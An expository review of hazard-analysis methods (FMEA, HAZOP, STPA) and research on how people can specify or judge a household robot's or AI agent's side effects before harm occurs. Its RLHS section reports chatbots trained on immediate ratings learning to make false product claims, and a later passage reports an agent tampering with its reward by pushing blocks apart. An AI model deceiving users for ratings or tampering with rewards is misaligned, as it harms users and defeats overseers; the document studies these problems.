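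Their handbook gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The engineers expected the legs to produce false signals as they unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface. In another example, a rental company in Washington State had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The movement of a ferry set off the devices, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks removed the disabled cars.

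Slides published by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, distinguish unreliable systems from unsafe ones. A robot that often runs out of battery in an empty corridor is unreliable but does no harm, while a robot that pushes every box across the rug is reliable but ruins the rug. The slides associate FMEA with failures that are not unsafe, and STPA with unsafe events in which nothing fails.

An STPA has four steps. The team starts with losses, meaning harms to anything that the people involved value. For the flat, these might be:

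- L1: a person is injured
- L2: belongings are damaged
- L3: the box does not reach the bedroom

The team then lists hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions around it. The handbook advises against naming broken parts at this stage, because doing so makes other causes easier to overlook. It also recommends keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards, because a long one is hard to review for omissions. Three are enough here:

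- H1: the robot or its box presses on a person (L1)
- H2: the robot or its box presses on furniture or other objects (L2)
- H3: the box touches a surface that it can soil (L2)

Analysts turn each hazard into a design rule, such as "the robot and its box must not press on a person". In STPA, naming losses is only the start, though some researchers treat it as a method in its own right.

Next, the team draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what receives them and what information comes back. The owner gives the planner a destination and can press a stop button. The planner sends commands to the motors, and the camera and floor sensor send readings back. The owner sees what the robot does only if she is in the room.

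In the third step, the team takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. The planner may fail to give it, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or too short a time. For two of the planner's commands, the result might be:

| How the command is unsafe | "Move forward" | "Stop" |
|---|---|---|
| The planner does not give it | A wet box stays on the rug (H3) | The robot pushes the box into the sleeper (H1) |
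| The planner gives it when it is dangerous | The box is already touching the table, and the robot pushes harder (H2) | The robot stops with a wheel on the sleeper's hair (H1) |
| The planner gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The robot moves before it has turned away from the table (H2) | The robot stops after the box has hit the table (H2) |
| The planner continues it for too long or too short a time | The wheels keep turning after hair has caught in them (H1) | The robot starts again while the sleeper is still getting up (H1) |

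In the "stop" column, the team has to look for situations in which stopping the robot does harm. Someone listing possible harms without the table would probably leave these out, because most people would assume that a stopped robot is safe.

In the fourth step, the team works out why each unsafe command might occur. The planner may fail to stop for the sleeper because the camera is broken. The camera may work, but the planner's state representation has no feature for people, so the planner treats the floor as empty. Or the planner may correctly command a stop, but the box slides on across the polished floor. Of these three causes, an FMEA would include only the broken camera.

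STPA would probably have had a better chance than FMEA or HAZOP of catching the danger in South Korea. The vacuum cleaner worked, so an FMEA would have had no failure to list. In a HAZOP, the guide word "other than" could have led a team from dust to hair, but the team might well have recorded only a tangled brush. An STPA team starts from an injured person and works out how the machine could have injured her, and someone lying on the floor is a fairly obvious answer. But that is easy to say after the incident, and a team whose members all sleep in raised beds might still have decided that the machine could reach only feet.

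Teikari rates the expertise the method demands as high, compared with medium for FMEA and HAZOP, and says that building the control structure can be difficult, especially while a design is still changing. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal version of the fourth step, meant to help new practitioners who get stuck there and to help reviewers find gaps in the scenarios. This suggests that gaps were hard to spot before.

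Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes of accidents that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Teikari, who reviewed several of the comparisons, also calls the results very positive. But he notes that STPA can take inexperienced analysts a lot of time, and that as of 2014 there were few applications without direct help from Leveson or her students. A comparison between methods also cannot show how many hazards all of them missed.

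### Hazard analysis of AI systems

The published safety frameworks of leading AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying hazards, but Mylius (2025) writes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that they do not describe a systematic method. Mylius applied STPA to a scenario from an earlier paper, in which an AI company uses an AI agent for its own research. He listed six losses and 18 hazards, then followed up one loss, one hazard and four unsafe commands to demonstrate the method.

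Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. His demonstration supports that conclusion better than it supports the claim that STPA finds hazards, because he assumed that an earlier threat analysis had already identified the hazards and used STPA to trace a known hazard back to its causes. The scenario was also hypothetical, so there were no later incidents to check the results against.

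He also cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA on the reliability of an ordinary software service. They identified defects, and finding these at the design stage would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. This compares the analysis with real incidents, but they had already happened, and engineers who know what went wrong may find the causes more easily.

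Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, wrote prompts for analysts who study systems containing AI. The prompts work much like guide words. They link each part of a control loop, such as the controller, the process it controls and the sensors, to characteristics of AI that could cause people to lose control. An analyst who knows little about AI can use them to look for problems that a general prompt would not bring to mind. Barrett and colleagues worked through one example and considered only a simple kind of system, leaving out those with several AI agents. They consider it an open question whether the prompts would work for far more advanced AI, and say there can be no evidence on this yet.

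Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three methods to an imaginary AI company that uses AI agents to write code. They based the company on public documents. With a method for analyzing early designs, they found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in those documents, such as not saying who was responsible for a decision. With the second method, STPA, they started from six losses and identified eight hazards. With the third, which examines how everyday work varies, they looked at how safeguards could weaken gradually without any single failure.

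The methods produced different kinds of findings, which Carlucci and colleagues see as a reason to use them together. The researchers left out FMEA because it covers how individual components fail, and HAZOP because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear intention. So their paper does not show how these older methods would have done on the same system. They also had no list of known hazards to compare the results with. They call their findings illustrative and say that a definitive assessment would require operational data that companies do not publish.

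They also expect that other analysts working from the same documents would have listed different hazards. They regard this as normal for methods that depend on judgement, and value the procedures because they let others review each judgement. But if one competent team finds a real hazard that another misses, the second team's list is incomplete, however carefully it followed the procedure.

### Using guide words to collect labels

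Engineers use these procedures to change a design, but the same questions could help an annotator who has to label harms before a robot has caused them. Teikari describes a Korean project to develop software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The analysts turned their guide phrases into questions that began "What is the consequence if", such as what would happen if a sensor value were wrong but within its normal range. They asked 20 questions about each of 19 software modules, a total of 380 for a single hazard.

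An owner could answer similar questions about her flat. For the guide word "more", the program could ask what would happen if the box slid further than the robot pushed it. For "as well as", it could ask what else might move, break or get dirty even if the box arrived safely. These questions take more effort to answer than a yes-or-no approval query, but a guide word may help her see a problem in an action she would otherwise have approved.

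The owner would have to keep the number of questions small. A flat divided into 100 squares, with a robot that can move in four directions with or without a box, has 800 combinations of state and action. Applying seven guide words to each combination would produce 5,600 questions. Engineers avoid this problem by dividing a plant into sections, which Teikari says should be small enough to miss nothing and large enough to keep the work manageable. If the owner divided the robot's route into five stretches, she would have 35 questions.

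Her answers would then have to become penalties. Suppose she says that the box could slide into the table and break the vase. The severity score from FMEA corresponds roughly to the size of the penalty, but the risk priority number does not. If the robot breaks the vase on one in ten trips past the table, and a broken vase carries a penalty of 50 points, the expected penalty per trip is 5. When the owner attaches the 50 points to the broken vase, the planner accounts for the probability. If she penalizes pushing the box past the table instead, she has to enter 5. If she attached 5 points to the broken vase, the planner would multiply by the probability again and get 0.5, and the robot would take the risk too readily. The detection score rates how likely people are to notice a problem in time, which helps in deciding how closely to watch the robot but does not belong in the penalty.

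Developers cannot turn every answer into a penalty. If the robot has no feature for the table or the vase, a penalty on the squares around them will be in the wrong place as soon as somebody moves the table. The answer is still useful because, unlike a yes or no, it shows which feature the developers should add before the robot starts work.

Engineers' record-keeping could also resolve the ambiguity of a zero in the penalty function. Rushton and colleagues found that some companies recorded only the problems that required action, while others made an entry for every guide word, even when the team found no hazard. The New South Wales guidelines accept the shorter record in most cases because it saves work, though they call for the team to record safeguards as well. For labels, the full record is worth the extra work because it would show developers which questions the owner had answered, and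 therefore which zeros she had considered.

Guide words help the owner think of an outcome more than they help her predict whether this robot would cause it. "More" may make her consider a sliding box, but she also has to know how hard the robot pushes and how easily a box slides on her floor. In a chemical plant, the people who designed the process and the people who will run it analyze it together and can correct each other. A robot's maker knows how it moves, but its owner knows that the table is unsteady and that a guest sometimes sleeps on the floor. A maker could run a full HAZOP on a few typical flats, then give each owner the remaining questions and a short account of how the robot behaves.

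## The view that people can name what matters without foreseeing the route

With guide words, the owner or the maker has to work out how an accident could happen. Some researchers think the owner can leave most of that work to the robot. She may not know that a box can slide across a polished floor into a low table, but she knows that the vase on the table must not break. If she marks a broken vase as unacceptable, and the robot can predict which of its actions would break it, her mark covers the sliding box, the snagged tablecloth and causes she would never have thought of.

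She still has to think of the outcome and judge how bad it is, but the robot's planner predicts whether it will happen. This could save her a lot of work, because a living room holds perhaps a few dozen things that its owner values, while there is no obvious limit to the ways they could be damaged. STPA also starts from losses, but its analysts then work out how each loss could happen.

### Locked until somebody says otherwise

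In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe a planner that works this way. They write that a user can tell a household robot not to knock over a priceless vase, but often lacks "the time, patience, or foresight" to say which other changes she would mind. She may also wrongly assume that the robot has common sense about cats and vases.

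The robot sorts its features, such as its own location, whether each door is open and whether each carpet is clean, into three groups. Free features may change, locked features must not, and unknown features are those the robot has not been told about either way. The robot treats every unknown feature as locked until the user frees it.

The planner then looks for the best policy that never changes a locked or unknown feature. It chooses numbers x(s, a), each the expected discounted number of times that the robot takes action a in state s. It maximizes the total reward

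Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all states and actions

where r(s, a) is the task reward. One constraint keeps the visits consistent with how actions lead from state to state. Another sets x(s, a) to 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

If the owner forgets to label the vase, the robot therefore loses time but does not break it. With a penalty function, a missing label counts as a zero, so the robot would not be penalized for breaking the vase.

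### Which questions to ask

The detours can be long, so the robot may ask the owner for permission to change some features. Asking about all of them would be tedious, so the planner keeps only those that the best route would change under some combination of answers. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to turn off a switch across a room, and its possible routes cross a carpet, move a box, or open a door. If no useful route would move the box, the robot has no reason to ask about it.

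Zhang and colleagues then allow the robot to ask the user one question about at most k features. The planner compares possible questions by regret, which is how much worse the robot would do after asking a given question than after asking the best one. Regret depends on what the user permits, which the robot does not know, so the planner asks the question whose largest possible regret is smallest.

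Suppose the robot has to take a box to the bedroom, and each step costs 1 point. It does not know whether it may soil the rug, open the study door or push a chair aside. It has four routes:

- over the rug and through the study door, 10 steps
- past the chair, pushing it aside, 12 steps
- over the rug without opening the door, 14 steps
- around everything, 20 steps

Without asking, it has to take the 20-step route. If it may ask about two features, the planner compares three questions:

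| The robot asks about | Worst case: what the owner would permit | Steps after this question | Steps after the best question | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug and door | Only moving the chair | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Rug and chair | Soiling the rug and opening the door, but not moving the chair | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Door and chair | Soiling the rug and opening the door, but not moving the chair | 20 | 10 | 10 |

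The robot asks about the rug and the chair, even though the fastest route requires soiling the rug and opening the door. Permission to open the door is useful only if the owner also lets the robot soil the rug, while permission to move the chair is useful whatever she says about the rug.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a small grid with ten carpets. Like an exhaustive search, it always found a question with the smallest possible worst-case regret, but it used less computation. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when many features were relevant and the robot could ask about only some of them. Here too, no person answered the questions.

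### When the robot knows no safe route

The regret calculation assumes the robot already has a safe route, such as the 20-step one, and the task is to find a better one. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider a robot that has no safe route. They require the robot to reach its goal and to leave locked and unknown features alone, since a robot that never moved would be "trivially safe".

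The robot starts with an estimate of how likely the user is to permit each change, and it asks about one feature at a time. It stops when it has a route that changes only features the user has freed, or when every route changes a feature she has locked. In the second case, the robot reports that no safe plan exists, and the user can then move the chair herself or give up the delivery.

The order of the questions matters. Suppose only two routes lead to the bedroom and both cross the rug. One also requires opening the door and the other requires moving the chair. The owner has a 50 percent chance of permitting a soiled rug and a 60 percent chance of permitting each of the other changes. A robot that begins with the likeliest permission asks about the door. If the answer is yes, it needs one more question, about the rug. If the answer is no, it has to ask about the chair, and then about the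 rug if the owner frees the chair. The expected number of questions is

1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 + 0.6 × 1) = 2.24

If the robot asks about the rug first, a refusal settles the matter at once, because both routes need the rug. If the owner agrees, it asks about the door and, after a refusal, the chair:

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 × 1) = 1.7

These figures come from the paper, which uses the same probabilities for an abstract version of the problem. Zhang and colleagues score each feature by how far an answer about it is likely to move the robot toward concluding either that a safe plan exists or that none does. Here the rug scores 0.75, and the door and the chair score 0.5 each. In simulations with 14 carpets, finding the exact best question took about 41 seconds each time. The scoring methods needed only slightly more questions and far less computation.

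### Contracts for events that nobody can describe

Economists have argued about a similar claim since the 1990s. Two firms that sign a contract cannot list everything that might happen before they trade. Economists call the contract incomplete if it leaves out circumstances in which the firms would have wanted different terms. Many attribute these gaps to the difficulty of foreseeing events. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, reply that this difficulty need not leave the firms worse off. If the firms can foresee their possible payoffs, meaning how well or badly each might end up, they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

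Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, gives the example of a laboratory that works on an innovation for a client. Neither can describe the innovation before it exists, but they can agree that the laboratory will later describe a technique, and that the client will either buy it at a fixed price or refuse it and pay nothing. If a useful innovation is worth 100 to the client and the price is 70, the client buys a useful technique and refuses a useless one, so the laboratory has the same reason to work hard as if the contract had described the innovation. For more complicated trades, Maskin and Tirole propose that one party announce what is possible and what it is worth to each side. The other may challenge the announcement, and large fines make lying unprofitable.

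Their result needs several assumptions:

- The parties can attach probabilities to their possible payoffs, and they agree on these probabilities.
- Once events have unfolded, both parties know the facts, and a court can check whether a proposed action is feasible.
- If two situations differ only in details that affect nobody's payoff, the best contract treats them alike.
- The parties can commit themselves not to renegotiate or, in the models that economists usually study, they are at least slightly averse to risk.

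Maskin and Tirole show how the third assumption can fail. In their example, a worker's widgets turn out blue if he works and red if he shirks. Nobody cares about the color, but an employer who foresaw it could pay for blue widgets, so a careful worker would not lose pay when bad luck lowered the quality. An employer who did not foresee it has to pay by quality, and the worker bears that risk. Likewise, an owner who named only what she valued would not mention mud on the robot's wheels, though the mud might be her only sign that it had driven through the flower bed.

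Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, answered with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous foundation. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, explains that their argument and a similar one by Segal rely on parties who cannot commit not to renegotiate. When the number of possible situations is vast, such parties do no better with an elaborate contract than with none. Tirole's example shows how renegotiation can undermine a contract. The client could refuse a useful innovation, pretend that it is worthless and then bargain for it. If the two sides split the gain equally, the client pays 50, so a price of 70 will not hold.

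Maskin replies that a large random fine can deter false claims if the parties dislike risk. But he concedes that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs. A textbook supplement from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku adds that nobody observes such mechanisms in the real economy. It says Hart later dropped the assumption of full rationality and treated a contract as a reference point. In that account, a seller who feels that the contract price is unfairly low may deliberately deliver worse goods. Maskin and Tirole designed their mechanisms to find out what fully rational parties could achieve, not as templates for real contracts. They concluded that economists needed a weaker notion of rationality to explain why real contracts are so simple.

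The argument only partly supports the view when applied to side effects. It assumes that people can foresee payoffs, which is close to what an annotator has to do when she names the things she values. It also assumes that the client can inspect the technique before paying for it, whereas an owner sees a broken vase only when it is too late to refuse the damage. The economists' result therefore supports having the robot stop and ask before an irreversible step more than it supports having the owner complete labels before the robot arrives.

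### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the literature on incomplete contracts to AI. They compare the designer of an AI system to an employer, and the system to an employee whose interests may differ from the employer's. A reward function that omits something people care about resembles a contract that does not cover every contingency. Ideally, a contract would specify the right behavior in all circumstances, but *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), summarizing their argument, notes that such contracts become complex and strange.

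People manage with incomplete contracts because laws, customs and shared expectations supply much of what the parties leave out. Someone hired to move boxes will walk around a vase that her contract does not mention. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that could replicate the mental processes people use to connect a contract to these laws, customs and expectations.

If that research succeeded, the agent would know what people generally object to, which is much more than Zhang and colleagues' robot knows. The owner would not even have to name the vase, since almost everybody objects to a broken one. But the owner would still have to name the chipped mug on the shelf, because only this household knows that it belonged to a grandfather.

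### The kind of harm and the exact manner

Negligence law also distinguishes an outcome from the route to it. A defendant is liable only for reasonably foreseeable harm, and courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted the exact chain of events. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, discusses how US courts should apply this test to AI agents that work with little or no human oversight.

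In one of Abungu's hypothetical cases, an agent that controls household devices turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep. A flammable object nearby catches fire and the resident suffers burns. The developer will argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular sequence of events. The resident will describe the risk more generally, for instance that software in charge of a stove might start a fire. The outcome can depend on which description the court adopts, and Abungu expects that judges could reach very different conclusions about the same accident.

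Abungu cites two legal scholars who favor the general description. Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk, and Maarten Herbosch if they could have foreseen the category of harm. Abungu applies the idea earlier in a lawsuit, when the court decides whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care. He wants courts to accept at that stage that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Courts would still examine the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether that carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury. He argues on grounds of fairness that developers who choose to build systems that perform well but are hard to interpret should not escape liability because the results are hard to predict.

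The law therefore treats the kind of harm as easier to foresee than its manner, but this is only weak evidence about annotators. A court starts from an injury that has already happened, and finding a category for a known injury is easier than thinking of the category beforehand. Abungu's proposal is also about who should pay, and he limits it to personal injury, so it would not cover the vase. A category as broad as physical injury is easy to foresee because it leaves out almost everything a planner needs. A robot can use it only if it can work out which of its actions would injure somebody.

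### The door and the cat

In their 2018 work, Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot has a complete model of what its actions do, so it can make such predictions. If that model leaves out the fact that boxes slide on polished floors, the robot will push the box, the box will hit the table, and the vase will break even though the owner locked it. Naming the vase spares her from predicting the collision only if the robot can predict it.

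The owner may also have to foresee the route, because the robot often asks about things that matter only for their consequences. Few people care whether a door is open. Zhang and colleagues point out that an open door may let the cat escape, but an owner who is asked whether the robot may open the study door has to make that connection herself. A lock on the cat's location would not help, because both papers assume that features stay as they are unless the robot changes them, and the cat walks out on its own.

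The default lock also covers only the features the designers gave the robot, though it does protect those the owner forgets to mention. If no feature represents the vase, the robot can neither lock it nor ask about it, so in practice the vase is as free to change as the robot's own location. Zhang and colleagues state that they assume the robot has its features from the start and the person understands them.

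Some harms concern things that nobody has yet had a reason to value. A household with an ordinary vacuum cleaner has no reason to care whether its floor plan stays private, but a household with an internet-connected robot that maps the rooms does. Before the robot came, the owner would not have listed the floor plan among the things that matter to her, and she could not have assigned a payoff to losing its privacy, as Maskin and Tirole's argument requires. Default locking can help here, provided that the robot has a feature for whether the map has left the flat. The robot will then keep the map until somebody gives permission for that feature to change. When it asks the owner, she may be considering the matter for the first time, and she loses the protection if she says yes in a hurry to get the box delivered.

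Locking everything unnamed can also leave the robot unable to do anything. Every trip across a room uses battery, wears the floor slightly and makes noise. Suppose the only route to the bedroom changes 20 unknown features, and there is a 90 percent chance that the owner would permit each change, independently of the others. The chance that she permits all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so the robot will usually conclude it cannot do the job safely. Even when it can, it has to ask her about all 20 changes first.

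A lock is also all or nothing, so a faint mark on the rug counts the same as a ruined rug. Zhang and colleagues suggest finer permissions, for example that a box may move a short distance, or that a door may be open as long as the robot closes it by the end. They also suggest asking about one box and applying the answer to all of them, if the user certainly regards them alike. Both would let the robot do more, but finer permissions give the planner many more cases to consider. The maker could free harmless features, such as noise and battery use, before selling the robot, but that takes foresight too, because noise can matter when somebody is asleep.

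## The view that people judge harms well once they are shown them

An owner who lets the robot open the study door in a hurry may not be thinking about the cat. If a program first showed her the cat walking out of the flat, she would almost certainly refuse. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that people are weak at predicting harms but better at judging them, so a program should do the predicting. The program works out what the agent might do and what would follow, and a person judges the result before any real harm is done. Her judgement is still an advance label, but she makes it by looking at an outcome, as people do when they label after the fact. She doesn't have to think of the outcome herself if the program comes up with it.

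### Rating advice before and after its consequences

The most explicit argument for this view comes from research on chatbots. Companies often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate answers and the chatbot learns to give more of the kinds they prefer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice as soon as she receives it is also predicting how it will turn out. A customer may give top marks to confident advice about which television to buy, but she won't find out whether it was good until she has the television at home.

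They start from the person's utility, the discounted total of what she gains or loses over the N steps after the conversation ends at time k:

U = Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is what she does, θ stands for her preferences, and γ is the discount factor. EU(s, z) is the utility to expect if the world is in state s and she is in state of mind z, which affects what she does next, such as which television she buys. Liang and colleagues then define two values:

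- The foresight value is the average of EU(s, z) over the states of the world that she believes possible.
- The hindsight value is the average of EU(s, z) over the states that a world model, a program that predicts outcomes, considers possible.

The foresight value depends on what she believes as well as what she does, so a chatbot can raise it by making her believe something false. This does not work on the hindsight value if the developers keep the conversation out of the information they give the world model. False advice can still change what she buys, but the model then predicts the result of buying it.

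Suppose a customer needs an 8K screen and none of the three televisions on offer has one. Liang and colleagues score a purchase that fails the customer's requirement as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the best buy scores 1. If the chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest television has an 8K screen, and the customer is 90 percent sure this is true, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the chatbot honestly tells her that none is suitable, she buys nothing and the value is 0. Somebody who rates the two conversations immediately will therefore prefer the one with the false claim.

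A world model that checks the specification scores the lie −1 and the truth 0. A world model that wrongly reports an 8K screen one time in ten still scores the lie −0.8 on average. Liang and colleagues argue that such errors do not teach the chatbot to deceive, because the chatbot cannot cause them by what it tells the customer.

To test the idea, they trained chatbots to give advice in three settings: shopping, restaurants and online courses. A program drew up three options, each with a price and eight features, and showed the full list to the chatbot but not to the customer. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, talked to the chatbot and chose one option or none. Under immediate feedback, it then compared two such conversations and picked the one with better service. Under hindsight simulation, it saw a simulated outcome before comparing them, for instance that the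 television lacked the resolution the customer needed. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons in each setting.

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. One shopping chatbot ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 but a true utility of −0.71, so its customers would have done better to buy nothing. When the judge saw part of the outcome first, satisfaction was only 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much weaker model replaced the large world model.

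Liang and colleagues then ran a separate study with 200 people, who used chatbots that had already finished training. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. People who bought nothing received no new information before the second rating.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight simulation |
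|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from purchases that people returned | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received nearly the same first ratings but clearly different second ratings. This is good evidence that people judge better when they know the outcome, but the participants learned the actual facts about their purchases, and none of them judged a simulated outcome.

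The experiments also concern users' own decisions, not damage to anyone's surroundings. The requirement was fixed before the conversation began, and a program could check whether a television met it by looking at a list. Predicting whether a box will slide into a table is much harder, and the person judging the damage may not be the one who suffers it.

The simulation must also run long enough. Liang and colleagues show that stopping it after N steps can make a comparison of two courses of action wrong by as much as γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. If γ is 0.95 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 20. The error could be as large as 6.8 after 20 steps, but no more than about 0.11 after 100. If the robot leaves a wet box on the rug, a simulation that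 ends at delivery shows a damp patch but misses any mould that might grow over the next month.

### Labelling behavior that never happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to agents that move through their surroundings. In its method, ReQueST, the developers record some movements in the real environment and use them to train a model that predicts what each action leads to. The program uses this model to generate trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and a person marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Four neural networks learn to predict her marks, and the process repeats until she is satisfied with what the networks have learned. The agent starts work only after that, choosing the actions that the networks rate highest.

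The program looks for trajectories that the four networks disagree about, rate very highly, or rate very badly, and for ones unlike any the person has already marked. The highly rated ones show her where the networks mistake bad behavior for good. Early in one test, the networks gave high ratings to trajectories in which the agent kept going past its goal into the far corner of the map. The marks on those invented trajectories corrected the mistake before any agent acted on it.

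Each invented trajectory τ maximizes

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

where J measures how useful a label would be in one of these four senses, p is the probability of the trajectory under the model, and λ sets how much realism matters. With λ at 0, the program can invent almost anything. A large λ keeps it close to what the model considers likely.

In a navigation test, the agent started at one corner of a square map during training and at the opposite corner, next to a trap, in deployment. Networks trained with ReQueST recognized every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods collected labels only on real movements from the training corner, which rarely reached the trap. Their networks recognized no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. When the agent started from the same corner in training and deployment, ReQueST did no better than the other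 methods.

All the marks came from simulated users that applied the correct answer. In the navigation test, the simulated user only had to check whether a point lay inside the trap, and the researchers wrote the model of the agent's movement by hand. They also designed the test to require a low λ, because the program had to place the agent in spots it could not reach from the training corner. In a car-racing game, where the model had to predict whole images, trajectories with a low λ looked less realistic, and the method worked best when trajectories stayed within what was possible under the model. This weakens the view, because a harm that nobody has met is likely to be far from the recorded experience, where a learned model's images are least reliable and hardest for a person to interpret.

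In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with people. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total steering it around the arena, and a model trained on recordings of these sessions learned to generate video of what the agent would see. Contractors then spent 10 hours rating the generated clips, using the mouse to draw a curve of how good or bad each moment was.

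Training with ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than training a conventional learner, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case before it learned to stay away from the edge. All the falls in the ReQueST training were mistakes the contractors made while steering. Repeating the process without the recordings of those falls made no significant difference to the agent's safety, so the program did not need an example of the harm to help the agent avoid it. The agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the conventional learner collected all three.

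This experiment is the best evidence that real people can give useful labels to outcomes that only a program has produced. But Rahtz and colleagues had instructed the contractors to draw negative values whenever the agent came close to the edge, so the experiment does not show whether they would have recognized a harm that nobody had mentioned.

A clip also has to contain something to judge. The clips lasted 50 steps, or less than a second of movement, since 900 steps took about 15 seconds. The owner might see the box touch the table and miss the vase falling. Rahtz and colleagues discuss a robot that holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. An agent nearing a cliff passes through places that look increasingly dangerous, and a person can give them low ratings, but the cup goes from safe to broken almost instantly, so there is no nearly unsafe state to show her. They suggest training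 the model on plastic cups and hoping that what it learns about dropping things also applies to porcelain.

Both groups concede that people cannot always judge what they see. Reddy and colleagues say a person may be unable to evaluate the results of managing a public transit system or planning a course of drug treatment. In a second test by Rahtz and colleagues, the agent received its rewards through the distance between two blocks, which it could increase by pushing the blocks apart. The researchers told the contractors to mark any approach to the blocks as bad, but they warn that future AI systems may tamper with their rewards in ways that people do not recognize.

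### A planner that lists its own side effects

A list of side effects can be easier to judge than a video. Planning researchers Klassen, McIlraith and Muise suggest in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that a planner could predict a plan's side effects before carrying it out, and ask a person which of them are bad. The planner describes the world as a set of facts that can be true or false. It compares the facts before the plan with those it predicts afterwards, and lists every change that is not part of the goal.

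For a delivery in the flat, the comparison might look like this:

| Fact | Before the delivery | Predicted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Box | In the hall | In the bedroom (the goal) |
| Rug | Clean | Muddy |
| Study door | Closed | Open |
| Cat | In the flat | On the stairs |
| Battery | Full | Nearly full |

An owner who reads this list does not have to connect the open door with the cat, because the planner has already done so. Zhang and colleagues' robot would have asked her only about the door. The fourth row appears only if the planner's model includes the fact that cats leave through open doors.

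The proposal depends on models that represent many facts. An engineer who writes a planning model by hand usually includes only the facts that matter for the goal. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise expect models learned from data to contain many more, possibly including some that the person setting the goal has never considered. They see this as a danger, because people who did not build the model are more likely to set incomplete goals, but also as a chance to reveal side effects those people missed. They have not tested this position on users.

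A long list would create the same problem as too many questions. The researchers describe ways to reduce side effects automatically, which could also shorten the list. In their example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and a beaver and a raccoon cannot cross the oil. The planner can minimize either the number of facts that change or the number of places the animals can no longer reach. The second count ignores changes that don't block anyone, so a planner could use it to decide which side effects to show first. It would put the muddy rug low on the list, although the rug's owner might rank it higher.

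The planner could also offer several complete plans and let the person pick one. Someone who knows that the low table wobbles may reject the plan that passes it, even if the model has no fact for the table and predicts no damage. This is an advantage over a list, which can contain only what the model represents. But the person has to predict the collision herself, and the researchers note that people will not always be able to spare the effort of comparing plans.

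The planner's choice of question also matters. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* that language models were better at judging actions in simulated household tasks after seeing everything that followed than at choosing actions beforehand. The judgments were good only when the models were asked whether a particular action had helped. When they were asked whether the whole task would succeed, useful and useless actions got nearly the same score. The study did not test people, but if they behave similarly, the owner would do better if asked about each row of the list than about the whole plan.

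### Eighty reviewers and 960 requests

AI agents that send messages and share files often ask a person for approval first. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how people's decisions depend on what they are shown. Their cases include requests that look harmless on their own but, combined with earlier steps, break one of the user's instructions.

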